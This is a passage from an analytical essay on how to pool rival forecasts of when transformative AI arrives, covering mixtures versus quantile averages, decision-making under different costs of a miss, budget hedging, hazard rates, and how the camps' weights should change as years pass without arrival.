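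For the quantile average, imagine each forecast as a pile of sand along a line of dates. Turning one pile into another means moving sand, and the cost of moving each grain is the square of the number of years it travels. The cheapest plan never lets one grain overtake another, so the earliest 10% of one pile becomes the earliest 10% of the other, and so on. The total cost is

∫ (Q(p) − R(p))² dp,

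where Q and R are the two forecasts' quantiles and p runs from 0 to 1. To minimise the average cost, choose the date at each cumulative probability separately. The best choice is the mean of the camps' dates, which gives the quantile average.

| Illustration: average over the two camps | Mixture | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gap between cumulative curves (years) | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Squared distance that probability must move (years²) | 98 | 68 |

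Each pool scores best on its own measure, so calling one of them "the average forecast" doesn't help to choose between them. Under the sand measure, 2037 is a good compromise because it is 8 years from each camp's mean, and two moves of 8 years count for less than one move of 16. That makes sense if a forecast that is off by 8 years is still fairly good. If the camps have rival theories, being near both of their dates doesn't make 2037 a good forecast. The choice also depends on whether a plan made for 2037 would be useful in 2029 or 2045, which varies by plan.

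The mixture averages the camps' cumulative curves vertically, and the quantile average does so horizontally. Taylor and Meng propose averaging along sloping lines in between. For the invented pair, tilting the lines from vertical to horizontal must turn two peaks into one at some angle. The number of peaks would then depend on the angle chosen, and past arrivals of AI can't guide that choice because there are none.

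### Averaging odds can produce the same peak

A planner can also end up with a compromise peak without averaging any dates. Forecasting sites often ask separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will reach a milestone by 2030, by 2035 and by 2040. A popular way to pool the answers to each question is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.

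Suppose each camp's forecast is a logistic curve, which looks much like a normal curve with slightly heavier tails. With a centre of m and a scale of s, its cumulative probability is

F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/s)).

The odds of arrival by date x are F/(1 − F) = exp((x − m)/s), so their logarithm is (x − m)/s, a straight line. If the camps have centres m₁ and m₂ and the same scale, the average of their log-odds is

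(x − (m₁ + m₂)/2)/s,

which belongs to a logistic curve centred halfway between them. The quantiles give the same answer. Each camp's p quantile is its centre plus s × ln(p/(1 − p)), and averaging the two changes only the centre. With equal weights and equal scales, the geometric mean of odds at each date is therefore exactly the quantile average.

If the camps' forecasts differ in spread, the odds pool and the quantile average give different results, but the odds pool still has a single peak between the camps. If one camp's forecast is centred on 2029 with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the other's on 2045 with a standard deviation of 6 years, the odds pool peaks at 2033 with a standard deviation of 3 years. The quantile average peaks at 2037 with a standard deviation of 4 years.

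The odds method's answer also depends on how someone divides up the dates. If the two camps' forecasts are logistic, with centres of 2029 and 2045 and standard deviations of 4 years, each camp gives about 5% to arrival from 2035 to 2039. Pooling those two probabilities directly, using the geometric mean of the odds, also gives about 5%. But pooling the camps' probabilities of arrival by 2035 and by 2039 separately, then subtracting the first result from the second, gives 42%.

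This is the main objection in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. In its example, three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling the figures to 100% would fix the total, but the answer about one outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

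Replies to *Average probabilities, not log odds* defend averaging log-odds. One commenter reports that it consistently beats averaging probabilities on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. Another ran a simulation in which experts all watched the same evidence build up but stopped at different times. The experts who had seen the most evidence tended to give the most extreme probabilities, and averaging log-odds gave those probabilities more influence.

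These are good reasons to use the method for a single yes-or-no question, but they don't show that a curve built from many such answers has its probability in the right years. In the logistic example, the short camp gives odds of about 38 to 1 that AI will have arrived by 2037, the long camp gives the same odds that it won't have, and the two cancel to 50%. A few years earlier the long camp is the more certain of the two, and a few years later the short camp is. The pooled probability that AI has arrived therefore climbs steeply around 2037, which creates a peak in years when both camps think AI is unlikely to arrive.

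## Which curve gives better plans for a particular date?

How well a plan tied to a date does depends on when AI arrives, so comparing plans means weighting the possible arrival dates by their probabilities. If the camp weights are the planner's probabilities that each camp is right, the mixture is the curve to use. Switching between the two pools moves the best target date by eight years for some plans and not at all for others.

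### Averaging what the camps expect

Let u(a, x) be the value of an act a if AI arrives at date x. Under the mixture, the expected value of the act is

∫ u(a, x) × (w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x)) dx = w₁E₁(a) + w₂E₂(a),

where f₁ and f₂ are the camps' densities, and E₁(a) and E₂(a) are the values that each camp expects from its own forecast. What holds for bets such as the refused ticket therefore holds for any act: if both camps expect act a to do better than act b, so does someone who uses the mixture, whatever the weights.

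This argument holds only if the camps share values. Suppose a bill is worth +1 to the short camp if AI arrives before 2033 and −5 if it arrives later, and the long camp's values are the reverse. Each camp is about 98% sure of the outcome it likes, so each expects a gain of about 0.9. A planner who averages the camps' probabilities and values gives each outcome a 50% chance and a value of −2, and so expects a loss of 2 from a bill that both camps support. The camps agree about the bill only because they disagree about both the date and what is good, and it isn't obvious that a planner should respect such an agreement.

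The weights also need a justification. They make no difference when both camps prefer the same act, but they decide the plan when the camps prefer different ones. If the weights only reflect how many people joined each camp, the plan in those cases depends on headcount. A planner who thinks that the camps hold separate evidence, or that their errors partly cancel, has reason to believe a forecast other than the mixture.

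Finally, the act must not change the arrival date. Suppose a defence will be ready at the start of 2032, and a planner can also press for a slowdown that would move both camps' dates two years later. The slowdown raises the chance that the defence is ready in time from 53% to 65% under the mixture, and from 89% to 96% under the quantile average. The planner can't get these figures from a single published curve, because they require each camp's forecasts with and without the slowdown. The mixture still works if the camps provide both forecasts.

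A similar problem arises if the camps disagree about what would happen after AI arrives on a given date. A short camp that expects AI to improve itself very quickly may think a defence would hold for a month, while the long camp thinks it would hold for years. A pooled curve of dates leaves out this disagreement, so the planner should ask each camp what it expects the whole plan to achieve and average the answers.

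### The best target depends on what a miss costs

If a planner has to pick one target date and the penalty for a miss is the square of the number of years, the best target is the mean of the forecast. The mean is 2037 in both pools, but the typical (root-mean-square) miss is 9.2 years under the mixture and 4 years under the quantile average.

If each year of error is equally bad, the best target is the median. Moving the target slightly later reduces the error if AI arrives after it and increases the error if AI arrives before it, so the best target is the date where the two are equally likely. That is 2033 under the mixture and 2037 under the quantile average. Under the mixture, the expected error is 8.1 years for a target of 2033 and 8.3 years for 2037, a difference of only about two months.

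Being late is often worse than being early. If each year of lateness costs c times as much as each year of earliness, the planner should be ready by the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 1/(1 + c). When lateness costs nine times as much, this is the 10% quantile, so the planner has a 90% chance of being ready before AI arrives. The date is about 2027.3 under the mixture and 2031.9 under the quantile average. (Without the probability that the normal curves give to dates before 2027, these would be about 2028.2 and 2032.0.)

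The choice of pool makes a large difference here. Someone who prepares by 2031.9 has a 47% chance of being too late under the mixture, compared with 10% under the other pool.

Other plans work only if AI arrives close to the target. An example might be a team of specialists whose knowledge of current systems soon goes out of date. If AI must arrive within two years of the target, the best target under the mixture is about 2029, with a 35% chance of success, compared with 6% for 2037. Under the quantile average, the chances are almost reversed, with 6% for 2029 and 38% for 2037.

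| Illustration: cost of a miss | Best target, mixture | Best target, quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the years missed | 2037 | 2037 |
| The same for every year missed | 2033 | 2037 |
| Nine times as much per year late as per year early | 2027.3 | 2031.9 |
| Total failure beyond two years either way | about 2029 | 2037 |

### Why the best plan can jump

Squared loss keeps growing with the size of the miss, so a planner who uses it always wants a date that isn't too far from either camp's. But once a plan has failed completely, a bigger miss does little more harm. If the specialists' knowledge is already useless, it hardly matters whether they were five years off or fifteen. Statisticians call a loss that stops growing in this way a bounded loss.

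In a doctoral thesis, Smith (1977), in *Problems in Bayesian Statistics Relating to Discontinuous Phenomena, Catastrophe Theory, and Forecasting*, worked out what a bounded loss does when a belief has two parts. One of the losses in the thesis amounts to giving a plan aimed at date d the value

exp(−(x − d)²/(2τ²))

if the event happens at date x. Here τ is the plan's tolerance in years. A miss of τ leaves 61% of the plan's value, a miss of 2τ leaves 14%, and a miss of 3τ leaves about 1%.

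If a camp's forecast is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected value of the plan is

τ/√(σ² + τ²) × exp(−(d − μ)²/(2(σ² + τ²))).

As a function of the target d, this is a bell-shaped curve centred on the camp's mean, but wider than the camp's forecast. Under the mixture, the plan's expected value is the weighted average of two such curves. This average has two peaks, and so two rival best targets, exactly when the curves are far enough apart. For two camps with the same standard deviation s and equal weights, Smith finds that this happens when the square of the gap between their means exceeds 4(s² + τ²). If both invented camps had a standard deviation of 4 years, the plan would have two rival best targets for any tolerance τ below about 6.9 years.

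With a small tolerance, the best target is near the highest peak of the forecast. As the tolerance grows, the best target moves to the mean. The table shows this for the invented camps, whose spreads differ, with all values calculated under the mixture.

| Illustration: tolerance in years | Best target | Share of full value expected there | Share expected with a target of 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
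| 2 | 2029.1 | 36% | 8% |
| 4 | 2029.4 | 47% | 24% |
| 6 | 2030.4 | 54% | 44% |
| 10 | 2034.4 | 71% | 70% |
| 20 | 2036.5 | 90% | 90% |

Someone using the quantile average would aim at 2037 in every row. They would lose more than three quarters of the achievable value with a tolerance of 2 years and almost none with a tolerance of 10.

Smith also argues that the mean can be a poor target when the two halves of a belief are far apart. A common argument for the mean is that it must be roughly the best target for any smooth, symmetric loss, because such losses resemble squared error when misses are small. But a target midway between distant camps will probably miss by a lot, so the resemblance no longer justifies choosing the mean. If the camps also have equal weights and equal spreads, the mean is the worst target between them.

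When two target dates compete, a small change in the camp weights can move the best target from one camp's date to the other's. If the two forecasts have equal spreads, the switch happens at equal weights. For the invented camps and the plan that works only within two years, it happens when the short camp has about 27% of the weight. The long camp needs much more weight than the short camp because its forecast is three times as wide.

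If the planner's weight on the short camp falls from 28% to 26%, the best target jumps from about 2029 to about 2045, while the mean moves only about four months, from 2040.5 to 2040.8. But the planner loses little by choosing the wrong one of these two targets. At a weight of 28%, a plan aimed at 2029 has a 20% chance of success, and one aimed at 2045 has a 19% chance. Aiming at the mean, 2040.5, gives 14%, and the worst target between the peaks, mid-2034, gives about 5%.

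Near the switching point, a planner shouldn't spend much effort finding the exact weight. Committing to one of the two dates, or finding a plan with a larger tolerance, is more important. A team that keeps switching dates as its weights drift could lose more from the changes than from staying with the slightly worse date.

Smith (1979), in *Mixture catastrophes and Bayes decision theory*, extends this work using catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how smooth changes can cause sudden ones. The military analysts Moffat and Witty (2002), in *Bayesian decision making and military command and control*, also take this approach, modeling commanders whose best decision can change suddenly when their circumstances change smoothly.

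The best choice can jump when priorities change slightly, even if the forecast has one peak. Bonanno and Zeeman (1988), in *Divergence of choices despite similarity of characteristics*, retell an example from a 1981 paper by Smith, Harrison and Zeeman. Many people with the same skewed, one-peaked belief about a quantity, such as a share price, have to forecast it. They win a prize if they are very close and pay a fine if they are far off. Those who care mostly about the prize forecast near the peak, and those who care mostly about the fine forecast near the mean. For some skewed beliefs, nobody chooses a forecast in between, not even people with intermediate priorities. Two people who agree about the probabilities, and nearly agree about how much the prize and the fine matter, can therefore announce very different forecasts.

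Bonanno and Zeeman note that, with this kind of prize and fine, lognormal beliefs can produce the jump but gamma beliefs can't. People often choose between these families for convenience, so a planner shouldn't read much into a jump that appears with only one of them. The example also means that two organisations with very different target dates may agree about when AI will arrive.

### Dividing a budget

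Most planners can prepare for more than one date. Suppose a funder divides a budget between two programmes. One works only if AI arrives before 2033, and the other only if it arrives later. Each has diminishing returns, so a programme given a share b of the budget returns √b if it works.

Let P be the probability of arrival before 2033. The expected return is

P√b + (1 − P)√(1 − b),

where b is the share given to the early programme. At the best split, an extra unit of money adds the same expected return in both programmes, which means that P/√b = (1 − P)/√(1 − b). Rearranging gives

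b/(1 − b) = (P/(1 − P))².

The ratio of the early programme's budget to the other's is therefore the square of the odds of early arrival. Under the mixture, the probability of early arrival is 50%, so the early programme gets half the money. Under the quantile average, the probability is 16% and the early programme gets about 3% of the money. Its share would be 99.9% using only the short camp's forecast and 0.05% using only the long camp's.

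If the mixture is right, a funder who gives the early programme 3% of the money gets about 17% less expected return than one who splits it evenly. If the quantile average is right, the even split gets about 17% less than the 3% split. Because these losses are equal, comparing them can't show which probability to believe. But the even split returns 0.71 whenever AI arrives, while the 3% split returns 0.98 if AI arrives late and only 0.19 if it arrives early. A funder who is unsure which pool to trust, and who especially wants to avoid a very bad result, therefore has a reason to choose the even split.

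The gap between the two budgets depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each doubling of a programme's budget added the same amount of value, each programme's share would equal the probability that it pays off, so the early programme would get 16% from the funder who used the quantile average and 50% from the other. If returns didn't diminish at all, the funder who used the quantile average would give the early programme nothing.

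Some programmes also achieve almost nothing until they reach a certain size. Suppose each of the two needs at least 60% of the budget to work. Both would then fail under an even split, so a funder who used the mixture would have to choose one. The funder would choose the early programme if the short camp's weight were 51%, and the late one if it were 49%.

Smith and Dodd (2011), in *Regulating Autonomous Agents facing Conflicting Objectives*, describe a similar problem for a battle group that must evacuate civilians from two districts of a city and then secure two others within a fixed time. The commander has to decide in advance how much time to allow for delays in each task. A compromise works well when there is plenty of time, but when time is short, dividing it evenly is likely to leave both tasks unfinished, and the commander does better by favouring one. This problem comes from conflicting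 goals rather than a forecast with two peaks, but a funder with too little money for two programmes faces the same choice. Smith and Dodd advise senior officers to avoid creating such conflicts, for instance by allowing enough time for both tasks. The equivalent for a funder would be to find programmes that are useful at a smaller size.

### Hedging and slow-paying work

In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns people with broad forecasts against planning only for the single most likely period. He divides one of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts by US presidential term and finds a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A plan made only for the next term would leave out almost two thirds of the probability. Ord also compares a minister who picks whichever credible date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has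 a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more against early arrival, because the world will be least prepared for it. By hedging he means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks people already working on making AI go well are hedging strongly, and may even be betting on early arrival, though he admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

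He would like that community to do more work that takes five or more years to produce results, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or training students. His main example is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to go from the first plan to a real effect on the world. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have without that risk.

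The same calculation for the invented camps gives very different answers under the two pools. The table assumes that a project starts at the beginning of 2027 and is worthless if AI arrives before it pays off.

| Illustration: years until the project pays off | Value kept, mixture | Value kept, quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 53% | 89% |
| 10 | 45% | 50% |
| 15 | 35% | 11% |

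Under the mixture, a five-year project has to be worth about 1.9 times as much as something that pays off at once, compared with 1.1 times under the quantile average. The mixture makes five-year projects look worse than the quantile average does, but it makes fifteen-year projects look much better. Extending a project from five years to ten raises the risk that AI arrives before it is finished by only eight percentage points under the mixture, because little of the mixture's probability falls between 2032 and 2037, but by 39 points under the quantile average.

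Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for the chance that AI arrives first. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, a bigger gap than any in the first three rows of the table. This seems plausible for unusual opportunities, but less convincing for people with several similar options, who would do better to take the fastest one.

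A slow project also has to suit the conditions at the time it produces results. Ord points out that if AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips and the public may feel quite differently about AI. He therefore suggests that people who plan for later dates rely less on the details of today's politics and technology, and avoid statements that would discredit them if AI takes longer than expected.

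### The case for concentrating on early arrival

In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt accepts most of this but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. His main reason is leverage, or how much a given amount of work improves the outcome if AI arrives at a particular time. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each of them matters more. Less will have changed by then, so the work is easier to target. He also thinks early arrival is more dangerous and that more dangerous situations usually offer more chances to help.

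Greenblatt adds that work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival carries over less well if AI comes early. If he is right, the budget example separates the two programmes too sharply, because the early one would also have some value if AI arrived after 2033. That would strengthen the case for it under either pool.

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, a forum post on career planning, puts rough numbers on leverage. The post starts from Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will happen: 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. It then multiplies the first figure by 3 and the last by 1/3, and leaves the middle two unchanged. Rescaled to 100%, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

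This reverses the choice in the post's example. Someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree, which would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to the end of 2036. Without leverage, the degree is slightly better, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 points against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for going straight to work. With leverage, the degree scores 61 and going straight to work scores 87.

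The multipliers are weak evidence. They are adapted from answers to a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and *Timelines to what?* says they may be totally wrong. But they let us compare the effect of leverage with the effect of the pool.

In the budget example, suppose a unit of success in the early programme is worth L times as much as one in the late programme. The best split becomes

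b/(1 − b) = (L × P/(1 − P))².

| Illustration: leverage of the early programme | Early share, mixture | Early share, quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 90% | 24% |
| 9 | 99% | 74% |

The budget split depends only on the product of leverage and the odds of early arrival. Switching from the quantile average to the mixture multiplies those odds by about 5.3, so a disagreement about leverage by a larger factor affects the budget more than the choice of pool does. For example, if one person thinks the early programme has three times the leverage and another thinks it has a third, they differ by a factor of 9. Even if both use the mixture, the first gives the early programme 90% of the budget and the second gives it 10%.

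However, early dates that a forecast almost rules out deserve little attention even after accounting for leverage. The odds of arrival before 2029 are more than 14 times as high under the mixture as under the quantile average. Applying tlevin's multipliers raises the share of attention that dates before 2029 deserve from 25% to 63% under the mixture, but only from 2% to 10% under the quantile average. For very early dates, the choice between the two pools matters more than any but the most extreme views about leverage.

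### Does early work really have more leverage?

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, Forethought, 2026) argues that the answer depends on the kind of work being planned. MacAskill and Taylor compare three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In each, the value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Most arguments about leverage are only about the reduction in risk.

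MacAskill and Taylor roughly estimate that the future would be 30–50% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Work on takeover risk aimed at the 2027 scenario therefore needs to reduce the risk by 30–50% more to be equally valuable. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately can probably achieve this. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend very large sums well in a year or two, so MacAskill and Taylor suggest funders focus on scenarios closer to 2035. For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, they tentatively favour the 2045 scenario, since society is more likely to survive to benefit from that work.

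These estimates are fragile. MacAskill and Taylor say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the 2027 scenario ahead. Their note is more useful as a reminder to count what a success would be worth.

Their advice to funders also depends on the choice of pool. In the invented mixture, 2035 is in the trough, so a programme that works only around then would need about eleven times the leverage of one that works only around 2029. Under the quantile average, 2035 is close to the peak, so the 2035 programme would need less leverage than the 2029 one. A funder who likes the 2035 scenario should therefore look for work that would also be useful in the 2040s.

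The note's argument about growth also depends on which pool is used. It says that the effective altruism community, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, has grown by 10–25% a year. If resources grow by 10% a year from 2027 until AI arrives, the expected growth is 3.9-fold under the mixture and 2.8-fold under the quantile average. At 25% a year, it is 69-fold and 14-fold. The two pools have the same mean date, but the mixture gives much more probability to late dates, which leave more time for growth to compound. Few movements keep growing at such rates for decades, and MacAskill and Taylor mention that this one could die out or lose its values, so the higher figures are best taken as a sign of how sensitive the calculation is to late dates.

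Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists reasons to plan for early arrival and reasons to plan for late arrival. Many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and some kinds of work, such as international agreements, may need many steps in sequence. Two people with the same forecast of dates can also reasonably prepare for opposite ends of it if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come with unusually early arrival, while someone who thinks it is very likely may see a real chance of success only if AI arrives late, and each should prepare for the case that matters most on their view.

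Delaney finds the reasons for early dates a bit stronger and suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's forecast, but calls this very simplistic. For the invented camps, the 30th percentile is 2029.5 under the mixture, which is close to the short camp's peak, and 2034.9 under the quantile average, which is in the gap between the camps.

### Decisions on which the curves agree

Choosing an action doesn't require a forecast if it is better than the alternatives no matter when AI arrives. Few actions are that robust, but some come close. Delaney thinks work on US government policy matters on nearly all timelines, and MacAskill and Taylor expect research aimed at early arrival to build a community that could later turn to other problems.

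The pools also give nearly the same results for plans that depend only on whether AI arrives before a date near the middle of 2037, because their cumulative curves cross there, at about 55%. A ten-year project therefore keeps nearly the same share of its value under both. This holds only near the crossing point, so for the invented camps it doesn't extend to projects that take five or fifteen years.

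If a plan's value rises or falls by the same amount with each year of waiting, only the mean arrival date matters, and both pools have the same mean. Suppose an organisation will pay 1 million a year to monitor AI companies from 2027 until the milestone arrives. The expected total is about 10 million under either pool. But to have a 90% chance of having enough money, the organisation would need to set aside about 23 million under the mixture and 15 million under the quantile average.

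## How should the forecast and the plans change if AI has not arrived by a given year?

Every year that passes without AI rules out part of each forecast. The planner then has to rescale the rest, and the two pools lead to very different warnings. The quantity to watch is the hazard rate, which is the density divided by the probability that AI hasn't arrived yet. Some forecasts start from such conditional chances. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains how Tom Davidson multiplied the chances that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in each year, given that it hadn't arrived before. He got an 8% chance of arrival by 2036, or well under 1% per year.

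| Illustration: hazard rate per year at the start of | Mixture | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 13% | 1% |
| 2031 | 11% | 3% |
| 2033 | 4% | 7% |
| 2035 | 2% | 13% |
| 2041 | 7% | 38% |
| 2045 | 13% | 59% |

(These are rates, so 59% per year at the start of 2045 works out at a 46% chance of arrival during that year.)

If AI has not arrived by 2035, the mixture implies that the early peak has passed and that the chance of arrival will stay low for a few years before rising again. Under the quantile average, there is no such lull, and the chance that AI arrives in the next year rises with each year that passes without it.

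### Where the quiet interval comes from

The mixture's hazard rate is a weighted average of the camps' hazard rates, and the weights change over time. *The LR2 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) derives this for another pair of curves. A camp's weight at a given date is its original weight times the probability it gave to no arrival by then, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. By 2035 the short camp's hazard rate is about 160% per year, so anyone who still believed its curve would expect AI within months. But the camp's weight has fallen to 0.14%, so it adds only 0.2 percentage points to the mixture's rate.

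Engineers see the same effect in hard drives. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) explains that a fleet of weak and sturdy models can have a falling failure rate even if each model's own rate is constant, because the weak drives fail first. Similarly, the mixture's hazard rate falls after 2029 because the observer has learned that the short camp was probably wrong, not because AI has become harder to build.

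The quantile average of two normal curves can't have a quiet interval, because it is also normal and a normal curve's hazard rate always rises. A mixture's hazard rate may always rise too. Bar-Lev and Letac (2010), in *Increasing hazard rate of mixtures for natural exponential families*, show that it does when the two normal curves have the same standard deviation s and their means are no more than 2s apart, whatever the weights. They credit the result to Block, Li and Savits (2005), in *Mixtures of normal distributions*. Liu and Liu (2008), in *The failure rate properties of a bimodal mixture of normal distributions*, find that the hazard rate can change direction up to four times when the standard deviations differ. For the invented pair, it changes direction twice, in mid-2029 and late 2034.

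Skewed forecasts weaken the contrast, and wide ones remove the second rise in the hazard rate. If the camps have lognormal curves with median waits of 2 and 18 years from the start of 2027 and a log-spread of 0.5, the mixture's hazard rate is 27% per year in 2029, 3% in 2035 and 9% in 2045. The quantile average (taken over waiting times) gives 0.2%, 13% and 19% for the same years. With a log-spread of 0.9, which is closer to real forecasts, the mixture's rate falls from 16% in 2029 to 6% in 2035 and 5% in 2045.

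### Updating the camp weights

Suppose AI has not arrived by the start of 2033. The short camp gave this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the long camp gave it 97.7%. *Combining Evidence* (Evans and Guo, 2022) sets out the exact rule for updating a mixture, which is to multiply each forecast's weight by the probability it gave to what then happened and rescale the weights to sum to 100%. The long camp's weight rises from 50% to about 98%. The mixture's median moves from 2033 to 2045, and the chance of arrival in the next two years is about 5%.

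Suppose the observer has lost the old forecasts and asks both camps for new ones. Each camp drops the dates that have passed and rescales the rest of its curve. The short camp's remaining probability lies just after 2033, so it gives a 94% chance of arrival within two years, while the long camp gives 3%. Pooling the new forecasts at equal weights again gives 48%, which is about ten times too high.

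| Illustration: no AI by the start of | Long camp's updated weight | Arrival within two years, mixture | The same, weights left at one half | The same, quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 67% | 23% | 34% | 5% |
| 2031 | 86% | 13% | 43% | 10% |
| 2033 | 98% | 5% | 48% | 18% |
| 2035 | 99.9% | 5% | 51% | 28% |

With fixed weights, the forecast becomes more alarming each time the short camp is wrong.

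*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang 2024) illustrates the mistake with a thought experiment. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain there will be a severe one. When they learn that an outbreak has occurred, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these new opinions has no reason to prefer either, because they don't know that Alice had thought an outbreak unlikely. The rule above takes this into account and cuts Alice's weight from 50% to 9%.

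Some theorists have wanted a pool that gives the same answer whether people update before or after pooling. One such pool multiplies the forecasts' densities, each raised to the power of its weight. For the invented pair, this gives a normal curve with a mean of 2030.6 and a standard deviation of 2.7 years. If AI has not arrived by 2033, the pool gives a 73% chance that it will arrive in the next two years. The order of updating and pooling makes no difference because the weights never change, so the short camp keeps its full influence even after its forecast has failed. This example supports Yang's argument that the requirement is a poor one when people start from different beliefs.

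The planner can foresee how far the weights will move, but not in which direction. The mixture gives a 50% chance of no arrival by 2033, which would raise the long camp's weight to 97.7%, and a 50% chance of arrival, which would lower it to 2.3%. These average to 50%, the camp's starting weight. *Predictable updating about AI risk* uses this kind of reasoning to show more generally that nobody can coherently give more than a 50% chance that their probability for something will later double.

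### How much does a quiet year prove?

The 98% figure depends on the short camp's thin tail. With the wider lognormal curves, the long camp's weight at the start of 2033 would be 89%. The 98% figure also depends on one of the two camps being right. If the observer had given each camp 40% and spread the other 20% evenly over the century from 2027, the long camp would end up with 66% and the even spread with 32%. The short camp's failure is evidence for any view that gave more probability to a long wait, including views that neither camp holds.

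A year without AI's arrival can even raise the chance that it arrives in the next one. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, imagine a tourist at a bus stop late in the evening. There is a 60% chance that the buses are still running, and if they are, one is equally likely to come in any of the next six five-minute periods. After 25 minutes without a bus, the chance that one will come has dropped from 60% to 20%, but the chance that one will come in the next five minutes has doubled from 10% to 20%.

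The same would happen if the invented short camp spread its probability evenly over 2027 to 2032 instead of bunching it around 2029. If we ignore the long camp's small early probabilities, the mixture's hazard rate would rise from about 8% per year to 17% by the end of 2032, then fall sharply. People who say at the end of 2031 that AI must be close could be right about the risk, even though their forecast has been losing credibility for years.

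### Camps that move instead of waiting

All of this requires each camp to keep its forecast long enough for events to test it, which rarely happens. For example, the AI Futures Project keeps a dated record of the median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) given by two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from the end of 2022 until January 2025, and then he changed it.

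| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026 both moved earlier again, to a superhuman AI researcher probably arriving in 2027.

Time passing without AGI explains only part of the move to later dates. If Kokotajlo's curve in April 2025 was about as wide as one he published later, with a log-spread of 1.1 to 1.4, the months without AGI up to January 2026 should have moved his median six to twelve months later. It actually moved by almost two and a half years.

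Most of the rest of the shift came from evidence about the pace of progress and from changes to the group's own models. In August 2025 Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, noted that a burst of very fast progress had seemed possible that year but hadn't come. Such a burst might have produced AI that completes eight-hour software tasks half the time. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with him when he moved his own forecast to the end of 2029. Lifland moved his forecast in July after corrections to the group's timelines model, among other things.

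The reversal in April 2026 had equally mixed causes. According to the AI Futures Project, new AI systems had continued a fast trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. But Kokotajlo also changed the model's assumption about what an automated coder must be able to do. He cut the required task length, at 80% success, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because a new system, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two more ways to set the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

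These revisions mostly show that a camp has changed its mind. Very little has been refuted so far, because none of the medians in the table has passed yet. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but this leaves the observer unsure whose record to score. For example, it is unclear whether the forecast of November 2026 should inherit the credibility of the one from January, which it largely contradicts. Scoring the people instead of the forecasts doesn't help much. In 2021 Lifland's median was 2060, partly because he thought that people who work on AI safety lean towards early dates. He now belongs to the short camp, and his old forecast hasn't been tested yet either.

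The observer could keep every dated forecast as a separate entry in the mixture and take the weight for each new version from the previous one. That prevents a camp from recovering lost weight just by publishing again. But the observer must also judge how much of each revision the evidence justified, which will be hard for people outside the camp.

The group's intermediate predictions offer a better test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75%. The scenario had AI advancing from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, and without adjusting for other changes in pace, that advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. So the scenario was too fast, but by a year or so,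 not decades.

### Evidence other than the calendar

The weights can change before 2033. Any observation should shift them if the camps gave it different probabilities, and the size of the shift depends on the ratio between those probabilities. A camp can therefore gain weight from evidence it thought unlikely, as long as the other camp thought it even less likely. For example, the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one METR estimated at Anthropic. If the long camp would have given it only 0.5% (an invented figure), the short camp's weight should rise from 50% to about 89%.

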